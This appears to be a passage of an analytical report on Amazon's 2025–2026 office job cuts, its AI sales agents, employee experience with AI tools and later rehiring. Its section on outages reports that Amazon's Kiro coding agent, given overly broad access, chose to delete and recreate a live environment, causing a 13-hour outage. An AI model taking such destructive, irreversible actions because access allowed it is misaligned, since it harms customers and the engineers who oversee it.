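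McKinsey put the AWS field organisation at nearly 40,000 people in about 35 roles. Gardizy's *AWS Overhauls 60,000-Person Sales Team to Fix 'Fiefdoms,' Customer Complaints* reported more than 60,000 when Matt Garman, now head of AWS, still ran sales. The two figures probably cover different groups, so they are poor evidence that AWS sales has shrunk by a third.

### How an agent of this kind works

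AWS has not published the design of the agent that The Information reported on. A spokesperson said only that it "aggregates specialist knowledge from across AWS". However, AWS's *Powering agentic AI sales strategy with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) describes in detail the current version of Field Advisor, a similar AI assistant for AWS sales staff. Field Advisor may be part of the same project, but AWS has not said so.

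A technical question would pass through Field Advisor roughly like this:

1. A salesperson types the question into Slack or the customer database, and the software checks who is asking.
2. A "supervisor" agent, which runs on one of Anthropic's Claude models, works out what the question requires. It can search internal documents itself or pass the question to a narrower agent, for example one for product recommendations.
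3. The software retrieves relevant passages from product documentation, pricing rules and other internal material.
4. The model drafts an answer from these passages, and the software attaches links to the sources.
5. The salesperson reads the draft and decides what to tell the customer.

Engineers call this method retrieval-augmented generation. It is useful for a company whose products change often because the model doesn't have to rely on what it learned in training.

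Field Advisor must get explicit approval before it changes a customer record. AWS describes no compulsory check on its answers, only source links that salespeople can use to verify them. This is a weakness when the tool stands in for a specialist, because a salesperson who didn't know the answer may not notice that a source document is out of date, as a specialist might, and may pass the error on to the customer. Someone also has to keep the documents current, and the specialists are the obvious people to do it.

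### The company's account

AWS said it was trying to relieve workers of repetitive tasks, not replace them with AI, and that the agent would let specialists "focus on the most complex, high-value customer challenges".

This is plausible, but the same time saving could also lead to job cuts. Suppose 60 of every 100 questions specialists receive are routine and take ten minutes each, while the other 40 are hard and take an hour each. The routine questions take 600 of the 3,000 total minutes, so an agent that answered all of them would handle 60% of the questions but free only 20% of the specialists' time. With the same software, AWS could have a team of 100 spend that time on hard cases, as it says it intends, or it could manage with 80 people.

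The spokesperson repeated Kelly Nantel's October statement that AI was not the reason for "the vast majority" of the cuts, which by March presumably included the January round. In December 2025, a spokesperson had gone further and called the October cuts unrelated to AI adoption, according to HR Grapevine's *'Team mates'*.

### The agents for work with partner firms

The Information also described an agent that helps AWS salespeople coordinate with business partners. These partners are consultancies and other companies that sell AWS services or build on them, often pursuing customers jointly with AWS. EMARKETER's *AWS develops AI agents to automate sales workflows after mass layoffs* reported that AWS had introduced the agent the week before, and that it can update customer records after meetings and help salespeople decide which leads to pursue.

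The description and date fit the Partner Central agents, which AWS (2026) released on 16 March. The agents suggest next steps on a deal and simplify applications for AWS funding. According to CRN's *AWS Launches AI Agents On Partner Central*, Julia Chen, the vice president responsible, said they also flag deadlines, sort documents and automate "somewhat tedious tasks". In May, AWS (2026) added a feature that turns meeting notes or a call transcript into a draft record of a new deal and recommends corrections before the partner submits it.

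These agents were available to customers' suppliers and consultants as well as to AWS, so they were not only for filling gaps in AWS's own staff. They could still reduce the work of AWS employees who manage partners, since partners who get answers from an agent have less need to call those employees. AWS has not published figures on any such reduction.

### What AWS has reported about results

AWS reported in May 2026 that sales staff had submitted more than 120,000 prompts to Field Advisor since its launch. That figure probably refers to the new version, since AWS had already reported "hundreds of thousands of questions" in an earlier article. It averages about three prompts for each of the nearly 40,000 field staff, though the average must be higher among those who use the tool.

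The company also reported that the feature for creating and updating records saved some sales representatives up to two hours a week. If all 40,000 field staff saved two hours in a 40-hour week, the total would equal the work of 2,000 people. A realistic estimate would be far lower, because two hours was the maximum and applied to one group. The time was saved on record-keeping, not on answering technical questions.

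McKinsey reported larger gains from other sales agents. AWS estimated that these agents cut the time needed to prepare a customer strategy by about seven hours, and in one pilot, staff created 30% more sales opportunities. These figures deserve some caution because McKinsey is a business partner of AWS. McKinsey also reported, more persuasively, that AWS still struggled to prove that saving time improved business results and that many employees didn't know which agent to use or when.

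None of these figures covers the agent for technical questions. AWS has not published how many questions that agent answers, how often its answers are correct or how many specialists remain.

### Whether the agents explain the layoffs

News of the agents came soon after the layoffs, but the timing is weak evidence that they replaced employees, because AWS cuts sales jobs and introduces sales software so often that the two regularly coincide. In April 2024 it announced hundreds of cuts, mainly in technology, sales and marketing, and Garman gave "reducing duplication and inefficiency" as one of the aims, according to Campus Technology's *AWS Plans to Lay Off Hundreds of Tech, Sales, and Marketing Staff* (2024). AWS launched the chatbot Field Advisor that same month, too recently for it to have replaced those employees.

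AWS made similar cuts in July 2025, laying off at least hundreds of people the day after a summit about AI agents (Fortune, 2025). TechRepublic reported that specialists appeared to be among them. AWS has since mentioned more than 20 specialised agents in its sales organisation alone. With that many, a group that loses staff will often have an agent that does part of its work.

At least three explanations fit the sequence of events, and each would leave different evidence:

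| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | What is publicly known |
|---|---|---|
| AWS had a working agent and no longer needed some specialists | Specialists received fewer questions in 2025 because the agent was answering them | The agent was still in development in March 2026, though Field Advisor had handled product questions since 2024 |
| AWS cut specialists and then built the agent to cover the gap | The project began, or gained staff, after the cuts, while questions piled up | The Information's headline refers to AWS accelerating its agents after the cuts |
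| AWS would have built the agent anyway | Plans from before the cuts, and similar agents for groups that lost nobody | AWS had been building sales assistants since 2024 and had customers who disliked slow hand-offs |

AWS would most likely have built the agent even without the layoffs. In October 2024, a year before the first large cuts, it launched an assistant that drafts account plans, which could take an account manager up to 40 hours per customer, according to AWS. In June 2025, Andy Jassy also promised agents throughout Amazon. The layoffs may still have made the project more urgent, as The Information's headline suggests.

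The weakest explanation, at least for this agent, is that AWS had a working replacement. Fortune reported in November 2025 that although Amazon's office staff had AI tools, "human replacement has yet to materialize at scale". AWS could also have cut specialists because it expected the agent to take over some of their work later. Forrester suspected many companies of cutting jobs before their software was ready. A 2025 staffing plan that named the agent would be strong evidence that AWS made cuts based on that expectation.

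Amazon could largely settle whether the agent replaced specialists by publishing the project's start date and monthly counts of the questions that specialists and the agent each answered. Outsiders could check whether AWS later advertised for specialists with the same skills. If it did, the agent had probably not replaced them.

### What employees said about Kiro and other tools

There is more evidence about AI in Amazon's other office work, especially programming. For the Guardian investigation *Amazon is determined to use AI for everything*, Bansal (2026) interviewed more than half a dozen current and former corporate employees, who spoke anonymously. A software developer identified as Dina said that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, often produced flawed code that she had to fix or discard. She described this as "trying to AI my way out of a problem that AI caused". Amazon laid her off a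 few days after the interview.

Lisa, a supply chain engineer, found AI tools helpful in about one in three attempts. Even when they helped, checking the results with colleagues could take longer than doing the task herself. Another engineer, Denny, heard that an agent had saved a teammate about a week on a new feature, but he found dozens of comments on the code from colleagues pointing out basic faults. The teammate's estimate had evidently left out the time others spent reviewing the code.

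Some employees saw a connection with the layoffs. Sarah, an engineer who wrote detailed procedures for AI tools to follow, felt she was helping to train her replacement. Maria, a product manager whom Amazon laid off in January, thought that once managers claimed to have automated two hours of someone's job, they had to turn that into savings on that job title. She called this "the unspoken math". Her theory would explain how a small time saving could lead to job cuts even if the software replaced nobody outright, but she did not say she had seen managers make this calculation.

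Amazon spokesperson Montana MacLachlan replied that the "vast majority" of teams reported getting a lot of value from the tools, and that the company did not require teams to use them. A handful of interviews can't show how common the complaints were, particularly since people with a grievance have more reason to contact a journalist. But Amazon did not publish the feedback behind its statement.

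High usage is weak evidence that the tools were useful. Managers had dashboards showing how much their staff used AI, and some wanted at least 80% of their team to use it every week, one engineer told Bansal. *'That doesn't sound very healthy'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that by May, employees were running an AI tool on trivial tasks to climb an internal leaderboard. Amazon said that usage would not count in performance reviews, but several employees suspected that managers were watching it anyway.

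Amazon then closed the leaderboard, called KiroRank, saying it had succeeded in getting people to use AI. Employees told 404 Media they suspected the real reasons were cheating and the cost of wasteful use. One employee admitted to cheating after managers complained that they weren't using AI enough.

### The gains Amazon claims

Swami Sivasubramanian, who runs AWS's agentic AI division, wrote in June 2026 that teams which had reorganised their work around AI reported a median productivity gain of 4.5 times, according to GeekWire. Teams that only added AI tools to their old routines did not see the same results. If the people Bansal interviewed for The Guardian worked in teams that had only added tools, that could partly explain why their accounts were so different from his.

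Sivasubramanian's most striking example is the software that runs AI models for Bedrock, AWS's AI service. Six engineers rebuilt it in 76 days, although AWS had expected the job to take 30 developers 12 to 18 months. That is about 15 engineer-months of work instead of 360 to 540, or 24 to 36 times less. Part of the difference may come from an inflated original estimate, and nobody built the same software without AI for comparison. He also sells these tools and chose which projects to mention.

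Sivasubramanian said his division had kept the same number of people and given them more to do, which fits the growth in Amazon's developer numbers over the previous two years. If every team at Amazon instead became 4.5 times as productive but had the same amount of work, the company would need less than a quarter of its engineers.

In another project, six engineers began building the Amazon Quick desktop app, an AI assistant for office work, after Sivasubramanian concluded in late January 2026 that the underlying models had become good enough. Amazon announced the 16,000 cuts at about the same time and had most likely planned them months before. Executives planning the cuts could have expected such progress but could not yet have seen it in projects like this one.

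### The outages and the dispute over their cause

In mid-December 2025, a tool that AWS customers use to track their spending stopped working for 13 hours in part of mainland China. According to GeekWire, four people told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro make changes on its own, and that its change was to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon publicly blamed "user error", saying someone had set the access permissions wrongly. It said the same could have happened with any developer tool, and that no customer had contacted it about the interruption.

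The two accounts mostly describe different parts of the same event. Someone gave the tool too much access, and the tool used it destructively. Amazon did not deny that Kiro had made the change. It added a rule that a colleague must review access to live systems, which is sensible but uses some of the time the software is supposed to save. The Financial Times also reported a second AWS outage involving AI, but Amazon said it happened elsewhere in the company.

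Amazon's shopping site had four major incidents in one week in March 2026, and one of them kept customers from checking out or seeing prices for about six hours, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). An internal briefing note seen by the Financial Times described a "trend of incidents" in recent months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the common features, according to the newspaper's article *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. The newspaper also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior colleague to approve changes made with AI.

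Amazon replied that only one of the incidents discussed at the meeting had involved an AI tool and that none had involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer had followed wrong advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also denied introducing a new approval rule. However, Roytburg reported that CNBC had obtained an internal document with a promise of "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the site.

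Amazon's explanation is more reassuring about AI-written code than about the sales agent. A tool that answers technical questions from internal documents can fail in the way Amazon described, by giving a confident answer based on an outdated page to someone who doesn't know it is wrong.

The job cuts may also have contributed to Amazon's technical problems. Several engineers told the Financial Times that the cuts had left their units with more "Sev2s" to handle each day, meaning incidents that need a quick response to prevent an outage. Amazon disputed that the cuts had caused more outages, and neither side published incident counts. If the engineers are right, AI had not taken over enough of their former colleagues' work to offset the cuts.

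## Smaller job cuts and rehiring, spring to December 2026

When Beth Galetti announced the 16,000 cuts in January, she told employees that Amazon did not plan to make broad reductions every few months. By early December the company had made no other cut on that scale, but it had cut office jobs in at least five smaller rounds, three of them within eight weeks in the autumn. Its recruiters had also begun writing to former employees about AI jobs.

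| Date in 2026 | Unit | Jobs cut | Amazon's stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Robotics | At least 100 | A regular review of how teams are set up |
| July (confirmed on the 22nd) | Artificial general intelligence | Not disclosed | A sharper focus on what matters most to customers |
| 7 October | Mainly Stores, the online retail business | Fewer than 1,000 | A structure better suited to its priorities |
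| Late October | Devices and services | About 250 | A review of the division's structure |
| 1 December | Books, Kindle, Amazon Business, human resources | Fewer than 1,000 | A structure better suited to its priorities |

The numbers for March, 7 October and December come from unnamed sources, not from Amazon.

### The robotics cuts in March

Amazon cut at least 100 white-collar jobs in its robotics division, which designs the machines that move goods around its warehouses, two people familiar with the matter told Bensinger (2026) in *Amazon cuts more jobs; this time in robotics unit*. Scott Dresser, the vice president in charge, called the decision "difficult but necessary" in an internal memo, according to Ekpotu (2026) in *Robots Rise, Humans Fall*. Stocktwits' *Amazon Reportedly Lays Off Within Robotics But Says Division Remains ‘Strategic Priority’* reported that he also described robotics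 as a "strategic priority" and that a spokesperson said Amazon was still hiring in strategic areas.

These employees worked in the division that designs Amazon's robots. A cancelled project is a likelier explanation for their layoffs than replacement by robots, which Ekpotu's headline could suggest. In January, Amazon had stopped developing Blue Jay, a machine with several arms that could grab more than one item at a time, three months after demonstrating it. Bensinger did not report that this caused the layoffs, but Amazon would have needed fewer designers after dropping the machine.

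In late April, the Miami Herald reported 135 job cuts at a New York City office. They were probably part of the January round, since New York requires 90 days' notice.

### The rumour of another 14,000 cuts

In early April a rumour spread that Amazon would cut another 14,000 jobs in May. *Amazon denies viral reports of 14,000 planned layoffs in May* (Drecksler, 2026) traces it to an anonymous poster on the job forum Blind who claimed inside knowledge. The Chinese-language technology site Lei Feng then repeated it. The poster predicted a lot of restructuring, and The American Bazaar added that some teams in China might close completely.

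Another version came from an X account called Tech Layoff Tracker, which claimed that the 16,000 cuts were only "Phase One" and that internal documents showed 14,000 more for the second quarter, according to Free Press Journal's *Amazon To Reportedly Lay Off 14,000 More Employees In Q2*. A second article in The American Bazaar relayed further claims that the Alexa team had shrunk from over 800 engineers to 23 and that Amazon had used departing employees' explanations of their work to train the AI agents that would replace them. The article named no source except the X post.

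Amazon told the Indian newspaper Mint that the reports were "false and not based in fact", and it gave NewsX (2026) the same answer. By contrast, its spokespeople had declined to comment on the accurate reports of October 2025 and January 2026.

Amazon did not cut another 14,000 jobs in this period. On 4 June, *Amazon Lays Off 30,000 Employees In 8 Months* (Ziyauddin, 2026) still put the total since October 2025 at about 30,000. Layoff notices in Washington State support this. If the state had the same share of cuts as in the two large rounds, another 14,000 would have meant roughly 1,900 to 2,300 layoffs there. The notices that GeekWire reported in August and November covered 121 and 95 layoffs.

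The number may have come from a misunderstanding. NewsX wrote that the rumoured cuts would bring the total to 30,000, but Amazon had already reached that total in January. Someone who knew the planned total but had forgotten the October round would have expected another 14,000 cuts. This is only a guess, and the poster could have made the number up.

### Cuts to AI research in July

In July, Amazon cut jobs in its artificial general intelligence (AGI) organisation. AGI is a hypothetical AI that could understand and learn as broadly as a person, but Amazon's spokesperson described the organisation's work as building large AI models. The spokesperson told Millward (2026), in *Amazon Confirms AGI Layoffs Ahead Of Q2 Earnings Report*, that this work "remains one of the most important things we're working on", but that sharpening the company's focus meant "eliminating some roles". David Luan,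 who ran Amazon's AGI Lab, had left in the preceding months.

Amazon did not disclose how many people lost their jobs, but a later filing gives some indication. On 31 August, the company reported 121 layoffs in Washington, in both office and warehouse jobs. *Amazon lays off 121 workers across corporate and fulfillment jobs* (Schlosser, 2026) reported that the largest group was 49 people in one Bellevue building, ranging from entry-level software engineers and applied scientists to a vice president of legal. FOX 13 Seattle's *Amazon lays off 121 employees from multiple WA locations* reported that 66 of the 121 would leave by 20 October.

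That date is exactly 90 days after 22 July, when Amazon confirmed the AGI cuts and promised the affected US employees 90 days of pay, so some of the 66 were probably from the AGI organisation. The figure can't be used as a count of the AGI cuts because the filing also covered service technicians and administrative staff.

Like the reported cuts at Bedrock in January, these layoffs do not fit well with the idea that Amazon was simply moving money from older businesses into AI.

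### Three rounds in the autumn

Amazon confirmed the October cuts to its Stores division on the second day of Prime Big Deal Days, one of its largest sales. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that fewer than 1,000 office workers had lost their jobs (*Amazon Makes Fresh Job Cuts, Mainly in Retail Division*, 2026). The workers were in the United States, India and the United Kingdom, according to Reuters and Sinkewicz's *Amazon to cut nearly 1,000 white-collar jobs across stores division* (2026). *Amazon confirms job cuts impacting hundreds of employees in retail unit* (Bishop, 2026) lists customer service, support for independent sellers and retail engineering among the affected teams.

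Of all the rounds after January, this one best matches the forecast in Jassy's June 2025 email. He wrote that Amazon had rebuilt its customer service chatbot with generative AI and that many independent sellers were getting advice from an AI tool. Both could reduce the work of the teams that Amazon cut, but Amazon did not make this connection. Its spokesperson said only that "we believe this structure will better enable us to deliver on our priorities", which would fit almost any reorganisation. Figures on how many shopper and seller questions the software was answering, and how many still reached a person, would be much better evidence.

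A notice in early November covered about 95 jobs in Washington state. Amazon said these were part of the retail cuts it had already announced (Bishop, 2026, *Filing*). If Washington had its usual 14% to 16% of the cuts, the whole round was roughly 600 to 700 jobs. It may have been larger, because customer service and seller support could have a larger share of their staff in India than Amazon's other office work does.

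The first employees in this round were due to leave on 7 December after at least 90 days' notice, according to KIRO 7's *Amazon lays off hundreds of corporate employees* (2026). Amazon must therefore have told them by 8 September, a month before the press reported the cuts. It can evidently lay off small groups without attracting attention, so the table's list of five rounds may not be complete.

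Later in October Amazon cut about 250 jobs in devices and services, the division that makes Kindle e-readers and Alexa devices. Most were in software development, according to IANS's *Amazon lays off nearly 250 employees from devices and services division* (2026). The cuts came a few weeks after Amazon introduced new Kindles and tablets. A division that has just finished a set of products may need fewer developers for a while, whether or not AI helps them write code. Amazon was still launching Alexa products the week of the cuts, including an alarm clock, which also makes the rumoured team of 23 engineers harder to believe.

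The fifth round came on 1 December, during re:Invent, the annual AWS conference in Las Vegas. Reuters' source again said it affected fewer than 1,000 people, in books, Kindle, Amazon Business (which sells supplies to companies) and human resources, according to Human Resources Director's *Amazon job cuts hit HR, books and Kindle units in latest layoffs* (2026). GeekWire estimated a few hundred, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Confirms Corporate Job Cuts During AWS re:Invent* (2026). Amazon said the cuts affected "a relatively small number of roles" and gave almost the same reason as in October.

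*Amazon Layoffs Hit Hundreds as Company Says AI Isn't to Blame* (Grace L., 2026), published on the entertainment site Baller Alert, reported that Amazon insisted AI was not behind these cuts, which would be consistent with its denials in 2025. But the evidence for a new denial is thin. The statement spokesperson Brad Glasser gave KIRO 7 does not mention AI, and EconoTimes wrote only that Amazon had not said AI directly caused the cuts.

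### Whether Amazon kept to its plan

Galetti's statement has held up if read literally. Each later round affected one division or a few teams. If "fewer than 1,000" means 200 to 999 people, the four rounds with a known size total 750 to about 2,350 jobs, or slightly more if the robotics cuts went well beyond 100. Even with a few hundred more for the AGI organisation, the total is less than a tenth of the earlier 30,000 job cuts and less than 1% of the corporate workforce.

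She had also warned employees to expect smaller adjustments. Bensinger noted that in the year before the robotics layoffs, Amazon had made minor cuts in devices, books, podcasts and public relations, in addition to the two large rounds.

Employees could still reasonably feel that Amazon had settled into a rhythm of job cuts. More than four months passed between the robotics and AGI cuts, but only eight weeks between the first and third autumn rounds. Human resources and devices both lost jobs in the large round of October 2025 and again in late 2026. It mattered little to a recruiter who survived the first cut, for example, that the next one was not "broad".

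Amazon also explained the smaller rounds differently. In the statements reporters quoted, it cited priorities, focus and team structure instead of layers and bureaucracy. These claims are weaker and harder to check, because a company can describe any layoff that way. They may also be more accurate, since dropping a robot or narrowing AI research is a decision about what to build and has little to do with the number of managers above the engineers.

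### The approach to former employees

Amazon was also trying to rehire people while it made these cuts. In August 2026, recruiters for Swami Sivasubramanian's AWS organisation, which builds AI agents, emailed former employees about jobs in AI and machine learning. One recruiter called the effort "Swami's Boomerang Reengagement Initiative", according to Business Standard's *Amazon reaches out to former workers for AI, cloud jobs* (2026), which summarises a Business Insider report based on the emails. A "boomerang" is an employee who leaves a company and later returns.

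One email to a former employee read, "A lot has changed since you were here," and described the "really compelling work" under way in AI. A recruiter for AWS Finance offered another former employee a faster interview process. Some of the people contacted had been laid off.

Amazon spokeswoman Haley Silva replied that rehiring former employees was a long-standing practice across the company, and that people it had laid off could be considered for open jobs. She said the effort was not aimed specifically at people who had left because of the return-to-office order, and that the attendance rules had not changed.

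Her answer is believable, because large companies often rehire former employees, who already know the systems and need less training. But an initiative named after a senior executive sounds more organised than routine recruiting. Her answer could still be true if Sivasubramanian's recruiters were making a special push within a general policy.

The emails do not prove that Amazon regretted the layoffs. They would if they showed Amazon rehiring many of the same people for the same jobs, but Business Standard does not report how many people the recruiters contacted, how many of them Amazon had laid off, or whether anyone returned. An email to someone who resigned from a machine learning team in 2024, for example, would not be evidence about the 30,000 cuts.

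Laid-off employees whose jobs ended on 28 April had been gone for only about four months when the emails went out. Amazon had set aside an average of about $84,000 in severance for each job cut, which it could have avoided paying by moving the person to a new team during the 90-day search period. Either the new jobs did not exist yet, or Amazon was poor at matching people with them. The first explanation is plausible for AI work, since Sivasubramanian's division started at least one new product after Amazon had most likely planned the cuts.

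The approach also fits the less controversial half of Jassy's forecast, that Amazon would need fewer people in some jobs and more in others. It does little to show whether AI caused the cuts. Amazon could hire an engineer to build AI agents whether software had taken over a programme manager's work or that manager's job had never been necessary. The AWS Finance email could be more informative, because Jassy had named finance among the areas where AI was changing Amazon's work. If Amazon needed to rehire people to do ordinary finance work, AI had evidently not replaced them. But Business Standard does not report which job the recruiter had in mind.

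Amazon made the Stores cuts two weeks after the report on the emails, and Free Press Journal's *Amazon Cuts Nearly 1,000 Jobs In India, US, UK* (2026) covered both. The cuts and the emails are consistent, because someone who handled sellers' complaints usually can't fill a vacancy for a machine learning engineer.

### What executives said about AI and jobs in 2026

Early in 2026 Jassy told CNBC that many long-standing jobs would need fewer people. AWS executives sounded more optimistic. In June, AWS chief executive Matt Garman explained why Amazon was hiring 11,000 interns. Interns are temporary, but a company that expected AI to do most junior work would have little reason to recruit so many. Sivasubramanian said that month that his division had kept its staff numbers level. Two months later its recruiters were contacting former staff, so it was either growing or replacing people who had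 left.

Both men were talking about engineers, not departments such as retail support or human resources, where Amazon cut jobs in the autumn. Their claims and Jassy's claim about the total could therefore both be right.

Press reports again overstated what Amazon had said about AI's role in the cuts. In March, Bensinger wrote that Amazon had tied the 30,000 cuts to "efficiency gains from artificial intelligence" as well as to culture, a stronger claim about AI than Galetti or Jassy had made.

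### Checking the forecast against headcount

Checking Jassy's forecast requires Amazon's corporate headcounts for June 2025 and today. Subtracting the two large rounds and about 2,000 smaller cuts from the dated figure of 350,000 leaves 318,000. That number doesn't account for resignations or new hires, so it is not a current headcount.

Amazon's corporate workforce is probably smaller than when Jassy made his forecast, perhaps by tens of thousands. If 5% of office staff leave voluntarily each year, about 26,000 people would have left in the 18 months to December 2026, on top of the 32,000 job cuts. To stay level, Amazon would have needed to hire about 58,000 people, or nearly 39,000 a year. It hired at that pace during the boom of 2021 and 2022, but it is unlikely to have done so while making the largest cuts in its history.

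Amazon's total headcount is not a reliable measure of its office job losses. About 1.2 million people work outside its offices, and a 2.5% increase in their number would offset the loss of 30,000 office jobs.

Job openings are only slightly more useful. In the spring of 2026 Amazon had more openings in Washington than any other company, so it was still recruiting on a large scale. But a big employer always has many vacancies, and most of them may be to replace people who quit. The growth in the number of software developers at Amazon is better evidence of new jobs, because replacing people who quit would not increase that number.

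Jassy expected efficiency gains from AI to reduce Amazon's workforce. A smaller workforce would confirm the reduction but not its cause, since Amazon could also have cut 30,000 jobs to correct for overhiring.
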